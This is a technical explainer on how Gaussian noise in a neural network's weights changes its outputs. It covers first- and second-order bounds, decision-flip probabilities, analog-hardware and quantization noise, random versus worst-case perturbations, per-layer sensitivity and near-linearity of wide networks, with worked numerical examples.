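# How Gaussian noise in a neural network's weights changes its outputs: first-order bounds, gradient penalties and flat minima

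## What does it mean to add Gaussian noise to a network's weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights and biases. Training sets these values, but they can change afterward. A chip may store them imprecisely, an engineer may round them to save memory, or someone may train the network further on new data. Adding Gaussian noise means adding a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve), to each weight and bias. This is the simplest model of such changes and the easiest to analyze mathematically. Researchers use it to study how much a network's outputs change when its weights and biases do, and whether some ways of training produce networks whose outputs change less.

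### The network as a function of its parameters

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and θ is the vector of all d parameters, the weights and biases. Small image classifiers have a few hundred thousand parameters, and language models often have billions. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier ends with one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A language model works the same way, with one score for each possible next word fragment.

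Training chooses θ by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. Over n training examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ it is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where ℓ scores a single example. The gradient ∇L is the vector of the d partial derivatives of L, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore takes repeated small steps the other way, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), with a step size α. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, and describes how the slope itself changes, in other words the curvature. A Taylor expansion uses these derivatives at one point to predict a function nearby. For any smooth function g of the parameters, whether the loss or a single output, and with H now the Hessian of g,

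g(θ + ε) ≈ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·ε + ½ εᵀHε.

When g is an output, the gradient term alone gives the first-order estimate of its change. Whatever that term misses is the remainder.

For example, the two-weight network f(x; θ) = θ₁θ₂x outputs 6 when x = 1 and θ = (2, 3). The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (3, 2), so the first-order estimate of the change caused by noise of (0.1, −0.1) is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The true new output is 2.1 × 2.9 = 6.09, a change of 0.09, so the remainder is −0.01. Doubling the noise doubles the first-order estimate but quadruples the remainder, which is why the estimate works best for small noise.

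### Gaussian weight noise and its length

Gaussian weight noise is a random vector ε with d independent entries, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the entries lie between −σ and σ. Adding ε to the weights θ gives the disturbed network f(x; θ + ε). Each draw of ε gives a different network, so claims about noise concern averages or probabilities over draws. For example, Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, fixes one input, adds such noise to the parameters, and bounds the change in the output with high probability over the draw.

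The squared length of the noise vector is a sum of d squares, each with mean σ², so it averages σ²d, and the length itself is close to σ√d for large d. The standard deviation of the length stays near 0.7σ however many parameters there are. With σ = 0.01, the length is about 10 ± 0.007 for a million parameters and about 837 for seven billion. Nearly all noisy copies of a large network therefore lie in a thin shell at distance about σ√d from the original, rather than clustering close to it.

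A typical draw of the noise is long, but its component along any single direction fixed in advance has a standard deviation of only σ, so the draw is nearly perpendicular to that direction. Much of the optimism about weight noise depends on this fact.

### Output or loss, random or worst-case, fixed or relative

A change in the output and the resulting change in the loss can differ greatly in size. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) gives an example in which adding the same constant to all of a classifier's scores leaves its predicted probabilities unchanged, so a loss computed from those probabilities doesn't change either, however large the constant. The gradients of the output and the loss can also differ. Suppose the right answer for the two-weight network is 6 and the loss is (f − 6)². The network fits its example perfectly, so the loss gradient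 is zero, but the output gradient is still (3, 2). The noise above changes the output by 0.09 and the loss by only 0.0081.

Many experiments report accuracy instead of either quantity, and accuracy changes only when the noise is large enough to change which answer scores highest. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, score answers as right or wrong and note that, within some range of noise, a model may become less confident and still answer correctly. Steady accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the outputs have stayed the same.

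We can measure the effect of random noise by the average loss E[L(θ + ε)]. A worst-case analysis instead uses the largest value of L(θ + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ, as if an adversary who knew the network had chosen the direction. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, use both quantities as training objectives. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, study the worst case by bounding how much the margin can change when every weight in a layer can move up or down by at most a fixed amount.

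Gaussian noise in d weights typically has length about σ√d, but its component along the gradient is only about σ. A worst-case perturbation of the same length can lie entirely along the gradient, so to first order its effect is larger by a factor of roughly √d, which is a thousand for a network with a million parameters. A fair comparison has to hold the length equal. Chen and colleagues do so by giving their worst-case direction a squared length of d, the average for a Gaussian vector with σ = 1, and then scaling both kinds of direction together. A claim that a network is "robust to weight perturbation" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the perturbation is random or worst-case.

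Noise of fixed size uses the same σ for every parameter, but the size of a parameter is partly arbitrary. Replacing θ = (2, 3) in the small example with (20, 0.3) leaves the function unchanged, but adding 0.1 to the second weight now moves the output by 2 instead of 0.2. Adding 5% of that weight moves the output by 0.3 in both versions. Neighbouring layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A fixed σ can therefore make one network look much more sensitive to noise than another that computes the same function.

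Relative noise, whose standard deviation is proportional to the size of the weights it is added to, removes much of this ambiguity, though authors measure "size" differently. Tarawneh sets the standard deviation for each array of numbers in the network, such as a weight matrix, to a fraction η of the root-mean-square of its entries. Two studies of forgetting in language models rescale each draw so that its length is an exact fraction of the length of the matrix. That fraction runs from 0.9% to 2.5% in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and from 0.2% to 56% in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026). The two conventions are nearly equivalent because, by the σ√d rule, noise at a fraction η of the root-mean-square has a length close to η times that of the matrix.

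Studies of analog hardware often scale the noise to the largest weight instead. Jacobson and colleagues describe their noise as a fixed fraction of the weight magnitude, so that rescaling the weights doesn't change its relative size. However, their formula makes the variance, rather than the standard deviation, proportional to the largest weight. Read literally, this means the noise grows only with the square root of the largest weight, so scaling up the weights would make the noise relatively smaller. Values of σ from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the noise.

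### Where the disturbances come from

On analog chips, a network's weights are physically noisy. As *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) explains, each memory device holds a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage representing the input drives a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along each column of the array, so the memory itself carries out the matrix multiplication. The weights are noisy because programming misses the target conductance, every reading adds noise, and the conductances drift over time. On many designs, a single scale factor converts conductances into weights for a whole array. The largest weight sets that factor, so a few outliers magnify the error on every other weight, which is the physical reason for tying noise to the largest weight.

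Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, use a statistical model that earlier work had fitted to measurements of phase-change memory, one of the main device types. The programming error in this model is Gaussian, with a standard deviation that depends on the target conductance. It is about 0.26 microsiemens for a target of zero and about 1.06 for the maximum conductance. After programming, the conductance drifts according to a power law in time. With an exponent of 0.05, typical in the model for all but the smallest conductances, a device loses about 23% of its conductance in an hour and about half in a year.

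A loss that all devices share is not zero-mean noise. Karfakis and Gupta correct for it by multiplying the output by a common gain, which leaves only the scatter between devices. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) describes two conventions. The simpler one uses independent zero-mean noise with a separate σ for each layer. In the other, drift multiplies each weight by e^λ, where λ is normally distributed, so the disturbance scales with the weight.

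Jacobson and colleagues argue that assuming Gaussian noise is justified because a constant shift can cancel a non-zero mean, and because each layer sums so many weighted inputs that the total error is close to normal even when the individual errors are not. But Rasch and colleagues call the assumption a simplification, made because physically accurate distributions would be much slower to simulate.

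Rounding, or quantization, stores each weight in a few bits and is further from the Gaussian model. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) rounds weights between −1 and 1 to a grid with step Δ = 2^(1−b) for b bits. At 4 bits the step is 1/8, so no weight moves by more than 1/16, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size. Rounding is also not random, because the same weights always produce the same errors. Across many weights the errors spread roughly evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with a root-mean-square of Δ/√12, as Tarawneh notes. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) nevertheless fits a normal distribution to the measured errors, partly because the rounding operation has no useful derivative, whereas a network with added noise can still be trained by gradient descent.

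Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, tested how well Gaussian noise stands in for rounding error in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They rounded its weights to 4 bits, then replaced the rounding errors with Gaussian noise of the same power in each group of 64 weights, or about 11% relative noise. Accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing scores 25%, was 49.4% for the intact model, 35.1% after rounding, and 38.6% and 33.4% for two draws of noise. The rounded model falls between the draws, so the noise does roughly as much damage as rounding here, but two draws are too few to rule out a moderate difference. One reason to expect a difference is that 4-bit rounding sets 16% of the weights to exactly zero, which independent noise does not do. Tarawneh found rounding about as harmful as equally large Gaussian noise in simple fully connected networks, and up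 to about 1.5 times as harmful in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Those tests also disturbed the intermediate signals between layers, so they do not isolate the effect of disturbing the weights.

Gaussian noise describes further training least well, because training moves the parameters along gradients of a new loss, and those directions are far from random. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) still analyzes Gaussian noise in a simplified model, the product of two matrices. Chen and colleagues place fine-tuning between the random and worst-case extremes, depending on the data. They treat the harm from Gaussian noise as an empirical upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning, reasoning that training meant to improve a model should damage it less than random noise would. This argument is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't apply to training meant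 to do damage.

### The chain of reasoning

The argument for training networks to tolerate weight noise has four steps. If the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is small, Gaussian noise in the weights should change the output only a little. If the outputs on the training examples barely change, the loss barely rises, so the parameters sit in a flat minimum, a low-loss setting around which the loss climbs slowly. A network in a flat minimum should be robust, meaning that it keeps working on an imprecise chip, after its weights are rounded, or after further training. Some authors hope it will also be robust to changed inputs.

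The first step uses the first-order estimate, so it relies on the remainder being small. The step from outputs to loss needs more care, because researchers often need it in reverse. They train for a flat loss and hope to get stable outputs. Nagarajan states this reverse version directly, calling noise-resilience "a consequence of flatness". It needs its own argument, because the two-weight network's output changed even though its loss gradient was zero.

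## How far does the output move, to first order?

When Gaussian weight noise is small, the change it causes in a network's output is close to normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇f‖. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight, and ‖∇f‖ is the length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights.

### From the gradient to a normal distribution

Fix one input x and let ∇f be the vector of the d derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ. The first-order estimate is

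f(x; θ + ε) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f·ε = Σᵢ (∂f/∂θᵢ) εᵢ.

Each term in the sum is a fixed number times an independent normal variable, so term i has mean 0 and variance σ²(∂f/∂θᵢ)². A sum of independent normal variables is again normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Therefore

∇f·ε ~ N(0, σ²‖∇f‖²), where ‖∇f‖² = Σᵢ (∂f/∂θᵢ)².

The only approximation is replacing the true change with ∇f·ε. This estimate is exactly normal, even for a network with very few parameters.

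One example is a network with one hidden unit and four parameters, f = v·ReLU(wx + b) + c, with input x = 2 and parameters w = 1, b = 0.5, v = 0.8 and c = 0.1. The hidden unit receives 2.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.1.

| Parameter | Value | Derivative of the output | Derivative squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | vx = 1.6 | 2.56 |
| b | 0.5 | v = 0.8 | 0.64 |
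| v | 0.8 | wx + b = 2.5 | 6.25 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The squares add up to 10.45, so the gradient has length 3.23. Noise with σ = 0.05 gives the output a standard deviation of 0.05 × 3.23 = 0.162, so about two thirds of the noisy copies produce an output between 1.94 and 2.26.

The estimate leaves out the noise in v times the noise in wx + b, a product with a standard deviation of only about 0.006. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, derive the same normal distribution for networks with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. They call the first-order approximation exact as long as no unit switches between its two branches. This is correct if only the input or only one layer's parameters change, but noise in several layers at once creates product terms like the one above even when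 no unit switches.

The variance also limits how often large changes occur. For any t > 0,

P(|∇f·ε| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²‖∇f‖²)).

This bound follows from applying Markov's inequality to e^(λ∇f·ε), which has mean exp(λ²σ²‖∇f‖²/2). The result is P(∇f·ε ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + λ²σ²‖∇f‖²/2) for every λ > 0, and the right side is smallest at λ = t/(σ²‖∇f‖²). The same bound holds for changes in the other direction, and adding the two gives the factor 2. The bound is loose for moderate changes. In the small example, it gives 36% for a change of 0.3 or more, while the normal distribution gives 6.3%.

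With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated change at one input is below σ‖∇f‖√(2 ln(2/δ)), which is 3.3 standard deviations for δ = 1%. Dividing δ by 50,000 is enough to cover 50,000 inputs under the same draw of noise, and it raises the limit only to 5.7 standard deviations.

These formulas depend on the number of parameters, d, through ‖∇f‖², which is a sum of d squared derivatives. If one network has four times as many parameters as another and its derivatives are about the same size, the same σ moves its output about twice as far.

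### Several outputs, several inputs and other kinds of noise

A network with K outputs has K gradients, which form the rows of the K × d Jacobian J. The estimated change in the outputs is Jε, a normal vector with covariance σ²JJᵀ. The covariance between the changes in outputs j and k is σ²∇fⱼ·∇fₖ, so outputs with similar gradients move together. This matters for a classifier because its decision depends on differences between scores. Suppose two scores each have a squared gradient length of 100, and the inner product of their gradients is 90. The change in each score then has variance 100σ², but the change in their difference has variance (100 + 100 − 2 × 90)σ² = 20σ².

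The same calculation works for one output at two different inputs. The covariance of the changes at x and x′ is σ²Θ(x, x′), where

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced to describe training. Its diagonal, where x = x′, is ‖∇f‖². A small step of gradient descent on the example x′ changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, x′). An output that moves easily under weight noise is therefore also one that moves easily when the network trains on that input.

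The kernel normally changes during training, but Jacot and colleagues prove that in fully connected networks it approaches a fixed limit as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. They draw the initial weights from a standard normal distribution and divide each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the number of inputs, so noise with σ = 0.01 is initially 1% of the weights' standard deviation. Because the limiting kernel is finite, the effect of this noise on the output of a very wide network hardly depends on the width, even though the number of parameters grows roughly with the width squared. If the scaling were instead included in the weights, noise with a fixed σ would change the output more as the width grew.

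For noise with a general covariance matrix Σ, the variance of the estimate is ∇fᵀΣ∇f, and for several outputs the covariance is JΣJᵀ. Statisticians call this the delta method. If each parameter has independent noise with standard deviation η times its own size, the variance is η² Σᵢ θᵢ²(∂f/∂θᵢ)². In the four-parameter example, 5% noise of this kind gives a standard deviation of 0.130. If one random factor with the same 5% spread scales all four parameters together, as when every device on a chip drifts by the same proportion, the contributions add up before squaring and the standard deviation rises to 0.205.

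Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, apply the delta method to a different problem: estimating how uncertain a model's prediction is, given that the training data don't determine its parameters exactly. The true Σ is unknown for a large language model, so they replace it with the identity matrix and use ‖∇f‖² as the measure of uncertainty. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass.

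They tested the substitution on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to sort newsgroup posts into 20 classes. The identity matrix gave almost the same uncertainty ranking of test posts as a covariance estimated from all topic groups, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The correlation was slightly lower, 0.920 to 0.962, for covariances estimated from a single group of topics. Their use of the identity is an empirical assumption, which isn't needed for weight noise of fixed σ because the covariance of that noise is a multiple of the identity by definition.

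One draw of weight noise affects everything the network computes with those weights, so errors don't always average out. Grünefeld and colleagues average the predicted probability over the T word fragments of an answer. The squared gradient length of that average is

(1/T²)(Σₜ‖∇fₜ‖² + Σ_{t≠s} ∇fₜ·∇fₛ).

Averaging reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √T if the gradients for different fragments are perpendicular and equally long, but doesn't reduce it if the gradients all point the same way.

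When a network takes its own output as its next input, the same weight error acts at every step. If each step multiplies the state by a weight equal to 1, a fixed error in that weight changes the state T times as much after T steps as after one. Independent errors at each step would partly cancel, and the change would grow only with √T. Adams and Venturi therefore track the covariance between the state and the parameters as well as the variance of each. Even so, when they carried a single normal distribution forward through models of chaotic systems, its variance soon grew so large that the predictions became unstable.

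### The chance that a decision changes

For a choice between two classes with scores f₁ and f₂, where f₁ is higher, the margin is m = f₁ − f₂ and its gradient is ∇m = ∇f₁ − ∇f₂. To first order the noisy margin is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ‖∇m‖. The decision flips when the noisy margin falls below zero, which happens with probability

Φ(−m/(σ‖∇m‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A margin of one standard deviation gives a 16% chance of a flip, two give 2.3%, three give 0.13%, and five give less than one in three million.

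Suppose the four-parameter network accepts an input when its output exceeds 1.8. The margin is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, or 1.86 standard deviations at σ = 0.05, so noise reverses the decision about 3.2% of the time.

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) contains the same formula for noise added to the input of a classifier's last layer. The formula is exact in that case because only a linear layer follows the noise. For noise in the weights of every layer, it is only as accurate as the first-order estimate.

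A small gradient doesn't by itself make decisions stable, because the formula depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient. Dividing all scores by ten after the last layer shrinks both the margin and its gradient tenfold, so the chance of a flip stays the same. Halving the last layer's weights and biases makes a flip more likely under noise of fixed σ. The margin halves, but its derivatives with respect to those weights don't change, because they depend only on the layer's input.

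With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin m and gradient ∇m. The sum of the flip probabilities over all rivals is an upper bound on the chance that the prediction changes. The rival most likely to overtake the predicted class is the one with the smallest ratio m/‖∇m‖, which need not be the class with the second-highest score.

Rounding errors are not normal, but a weaker bound needs only their variance. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) derives one for a linear classifier with score wᵀx + b. If Δ is the rounding step for the weights and the bias, those errors contribute at most

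(Δ²/24) · E[(‖x‖² + 1)/(wᵀx + b)²]

to the probability that the rounded classifier and the original disagree. The expectation is an average over inputs, ‖x‖² + 1 is the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to w and b, and the denominator is the squared margin.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so the bound is much weaker than one specific to normal noise. For a margin of three standard deviations it gives 5.6%, compared with 0.13% for normal noise. With the guarantees in *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks* (Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag, 2017), designers can choose a deep network's precision without slow simulations of the rounded network.

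### Random noise and a chosen perturbation of the same length

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the first-order change from any perturbation ε: |∇f·ε| ≤ ‖∇f‖‖ε‖, with equality when ε points along the gradient or directly against it. For a perturbation of length σ√d, the typical length of Gaussian noise, the largest first-order change is σ√d‖∇f‖, which is √d times the standard deviation of the change under random noise.

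In the four-parameter example, √d is only 2. To first order, a perturbation of length 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.323, twice the standard deviation of 0.162 under random noise. Moving the parameters by 0.1 against the gradient gives a true output of 1.786, which is below the threshold of 1.8 and so reverses the decision. Random noise of about the same length crosses the threshold only 3.2% of the time.

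The difference is far larger in a network with a million parameters. Suppose its margin is ten standard deviations of the random change. Noise then flips the decision with probability below 10⁻²², so no realistic number of random trials would reveal a weakness. A chosen perturbation of the same length as the noise can shift the margin by 1,000 standard deviations, so one with 1% of that length is enough to reach the point where the decision flips. Tests with random noise therefore provide very little evidence about resistance to an attacker who can alter the weights.

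Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derive the full distribution of this ratio in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*. Their ratio η, between 0 and 1, is the first-order effect of a random fixed-length perturbation on the loss, divided by the largest possible effect. With k disturbed parameters, η has a density proportional to (1 − η²)^((k−3)/2), which concentrates near zero as k grows. The proof uses only the angle between a random direction and a fixed gradient, so the result also holds when the loss is replaced by an output. In practice, a chosen change to the weights of ResNet-34, an image classifier, cut its accuracy from 72.5% to 22.2%, while random changes of the same size made no visible difference.

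A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021), compares the worst-case change in the loss with the average change. For perturbations of length r, the worst case is proportional to r and the average to r², so the average becomes negligible in comparison as r shrinks. But the average is small partly because increases and decreases cancel, and a single random perturbation still typically changes the loss by about 1/√k of the worst case, however small r is.

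The same geometry first attracted attention in work on disturbed inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) includes a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The factor is smaller than √2500 = 50 because the random noise may cause errors only 1% of the time, so it must be well below the length at which errors become common.

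In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove that random noise in d dimensions must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful perturbation before it changes a linear classifier's decision. They extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat. If an adversary can choose the most harmful perturbation within a random subspace of q dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/q). When q is 1% of d, for example, the perturbation must be about ten times as long as the unrestricted worst case.

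In weight space, the corresponding boundary is the set of parameter settings where the margin is zero. To first order, it lies at a distance m/‖∇m‖ from the trained network, and the argument for linear classifiers carries over. A disturbance that is mostly random but slightly adapted to the network can therefore do much more harm than Gaussian noise of the same length. In a network with a million parameters, the best perturbation within a random subspace of 10,000 dimensions produces about a tenth of the worst-case change, which is 100 times the standard deviation of the change caused by Gaussian noise of the same length.

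The gap between the worst-case and typical change also depends on how the weights are allowed to move. If each weight can move by at most a, the largest first-order change is a times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If each weight instead moves by exactly a with a random sign, the first-order change has standard deviation a‖∇f‖. The ratio of the worst case to this standard deviation reaches √d only if all derivatives are equal in absolute value, and is much smaller if a few of them dominate.

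### How much each layer contributes

Because ‖∇f‖² is a sum over parameters, it splits into one share per layer. Let a layer receive the vector h and compute z = Wh + b before applying its nonlinear function. Let s be the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to the entries of z. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = sᵢhⱼ and ∂f/∂bᵢ = sᵢ, so

weight share = Σᵢⱼ sᵢ²hⱼ² = ‖s‖²‖h‖², and bias share = ‖s‖².

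Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, finds s by starting with a signal of 1 at the output and working backward. To get the signal at each earlier layer, it multiplies the next layer's signal by the transpose of that next layer's weight matrix, then multiplies each entry by the slope of the nonlinear function at that unit. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't.

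Noise in a layer's weights and biases adds an independent normal error to each entry of z, with standard deviation σ√(‖h‖² + 1). This error grows with the length of the input vector h, and s determines how much of it reaches the output.

In the four-parameter network, the output layer has an input of 2.5 and a signal of 1, so its weight share is 2.5² = 6.25 and its bias share is 1. The hidden layer has an input of 2 and a signal of v = 0.8, so its weight share is 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 and its bias share is 0.64. The output layer therefore accounts for 7.25 of the total of 10.45, or 69% of the variance. An inactive ReLU unit would contribute nothing, because its incoming weights would receive no signal and its outgoing weight would have an input of zero. Biases usually matter less than they do here. In a layer with 1,000 inputs of size about 1, they account for about 0.1% of the layer's share.

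Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, uses this product to compute the length of the loss gradient for each training example, treating each bias as a weight whose input is always 1. The same formula gives the length of an output gradient. Backpropagation already produces h and s, so the extra computation grows with the width of a layer rather than with its square.

Layer shares can be very uneven in deep networks. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) analyzes networks with random weights in which the length of h fluctuates around a constant from layer to layer. Each layer's weight share is then roughly proportional to its ‖s‖². If ‖s‖² grew by 10% with each layer going back from the output, the first of 50 layers would have a share more than 100 times as large as the last.

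The simple product fails when a network uses the same weights several times for one input. A transformer, the usual design for language models, applies each weight matrix at all T positions in a text. The gradient is then a sum over positions, and its squared length is

Σ_{t,u} (hₜ·hᵤ)(sₜ·sᵤ),

a formula that *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) sets out for loss gradients. If the inputs and signals are identical at every position, the share is T² times that of a single position. If the inputs at different positions are perpendicular, and the products of length are equal, it is only T times as large. Repetitive text could therefore make an output more sensitive to weight noise than varied text of the same length, provided that the signals also align.

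Hardware designers can use the shares to decide which layers need the most precision. If layer l has share Sₗ and noise of standard deviation σₗ, it contributes σₗ²Sₗ to the variance of the output. *Per-Tensor Fixed-Point Quantization of the Back-Propagation Algorithm* (2018) proposes choosing the precision of weights and intermediate signals so that every source of rounding noise contributes equally to the chance that the network's decision changes. Under this rule, if two layers differ only in their shares and one share is 16 times the other, the layer with the larger share needs a rounding step one quarter as large, which takes two more bits per weight.

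## When can the first-order estimate be trusted, and what can be guaranteed without it?

The first-order estimate ∇f·ε gives a bound on the true change in the output only if the remainder is also bounded. For small noise, the curvature of the output can bound it. For larger noise, researchers either track the error through the network layer by layer or average the network's score over the noise.

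### The second-order term

In a smooth network with small noise, most of the remainder usually comes from the second-order term ½εᵀHε, where H is the Hessian of the output. Under Gaussian weight noise this term has

mean ½σ² tr(H) and variance ½σ⁴‖H‖²_F,

where tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖H‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all entries. To derive these, rotate the axes so that H becomes diagonal, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the noise, so the term equals ½Σᵢ λᵢεᵢ², and each εᵢ² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴.

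Reversing the sign of ε reverses the sign of the first-order term but leaves the second-order term unchanged, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add. Divided by the first-order standard deviation σ‖∇f‖, the second-order term has mean σ tr(H)/(2‖∇f‖) and standard deviation σ‖H‖_F/(√2‖∇f‖). Both ratios are proportional to σ.

The four-parameter network with x = 2 computes v(2w + b) + c while its ReLU is on. The only nonzero second derivatives are 2 with respect to v and w, and 1 with respect to v and b. Each appears twice in the Hessian H, so ‖H‖²_F = 10 and the second-order term has standard deviation √5 σ². The term's mean is zero because the diagonal of H is zero.

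| σ | First-order standard deviation | Second-order standard deviation | Chance that the ReLU switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.0056 | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.089 | about 1 in 90 million |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.56 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3.23 | 2.24 | 13% |

The second-order part is about 3% of the first-order part at σ = 0.05 and about a third of it at σ = 0.5. The first-order estimate is more accurate for the overall spread than for a single draw, because the variances of the two parts add. At σ = 0.5 the total standard deviation is 1.71 (ignoring the ReLU), 6% above the first-order figure.

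The zero diagonal is typical of ReLU networks. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer, so its second derivative with respect to any single weight is zero. Noise then leaves the average output unchanged if no weight acts in more than one layer. Networks with smooth nonlinear functions lack this property, so curvature can shift their average output.

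A guarantee for every perturbation, rather than for typical ones, needs a limit on the curvature. Let M be the largest absolute eigenvalue of H anywhere within distance r of the trained parameters. Then any perturbation of length at most r changes the output by at most

‖∇f‖r + ½Mr².

In the small network M = √5, so a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.323 + 0.011 = 0.334.

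This bound is pessimistic for Gaussian noise. Setting r = σ√d makes its second part ½Mσ²d, while the second-order term has a standard deviation of at most Mσ²√(d/2), because ‖H‖_F can't exceed M√d. If H has zero trace and the network has a million parameters, the second part of the bound is at least 700 times that standard deviation. M is also hard to find for a real network, since it depends on the Hessian at every point within distance r. Measuring H at the trained parameters gives the mean and variance of the second-order term but doesn't bound the rest of the remainder.

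### What ReLU kinks add

A ReLU has zero curvature on both sides of its kink and no second derivative at the kink, so the Hessian doesn't capture the effect of noise switching a unit on or off. In the small network, the hidden unit's input is 2.5. Only a perturbation longer than 2.5/√5 ≈ 1.12 can push that input below zero, so the curvature bound is valid for shorter perturbations.

If b is −1.95 instead of 0.5, the unit receives only 0.05. With σ = 0.05, the noise in this value has standard deviation 0.112 and switches the unit off in 33% of draws. Because the unit's value can rise freely but can't fall below zero, the noise raises the average output by 0.019. Neither the gradient nor the Hessian predicts this shift, and the first-order estimate gives output changes that are symmetric around zero, with standard deviation 0.10.

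Large networks always have some units near their kinks. Suppose that the values entering a wide layer's ReLUs follow a standard normal distribution, that weight noise disturbs each value with a small standard deviation s, and that the outgoing weights have random signs. About s/π of the units then switch on or off, or 0.3% for s = 0.01. Each of these units was already close to zero, so its error is small, but the combined error has a root-mean-square size of about √(0.42s) times the first-order standard deviation, which is 6.5% for s = 0.01. Reducing the noise a hundredfold makes this relative error only ten times smaller, whereas in a smooth network it would become a hundred times smaller.

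### Why wide networks are nearly linear, and for which perturbations

Very wide networks can be almost linear in their parameters even though they are highly nonlinear in their inputs. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, trace this to the Hessian, which shrinks as the network widens while the gradient doesn't. Their simplest case is a network with n hidden units and a single input number x,

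f = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢφ(wᵢx),

where φ is a smooth function such as tanh, each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the wᵢ, which start as standard normal values.

The gradient has n entries vᵢφ′(wᵢx)x/√n. Each entry is of order 1/√n, so the gradient's length stays about the same as n grows. The Hessian is diagonal because each weight feeds its own unit, and its entries are vᵢφ″(wᵢx)x²/√n. The largest absolute eigenvalue of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry, so M is of order 1/√n. For perturbations of a fixed length r, the bound ½Mr² on the remainder therefore falls tenfold when the width grows from 100 to 10,000, while the first-order term stays about the same size.

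Liu and colleagues prove that M shrinks at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, in deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The result holds with high probability over the random initial weights, within a ball of any fixed radius around them. It explains why the neural tangent kernel of Jacot and colleagues stays constant while a very wide network trains, since a constant kernel is equivalent to a function linear in its parameters. Training changes each weight very little, but the total distance the weights move doesn't shrink with width, so small parameter changes alone can't explain the constant kernel.

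The theorem requires that the activation functions be smooth, every hidden layer be wide, and the output layer be linear. A single narrow hidden layer generally destroys the near-linearity, even if that layer is linear. Applying a nonlinear function g to the output f generally does too, because it adds g″(f)∇f∇fᵀ to the Hessian, and this term doesn't shrink with width. A classifier's scores can therefore be nearly linear in its parameters even when the probabilities computed from them are not.

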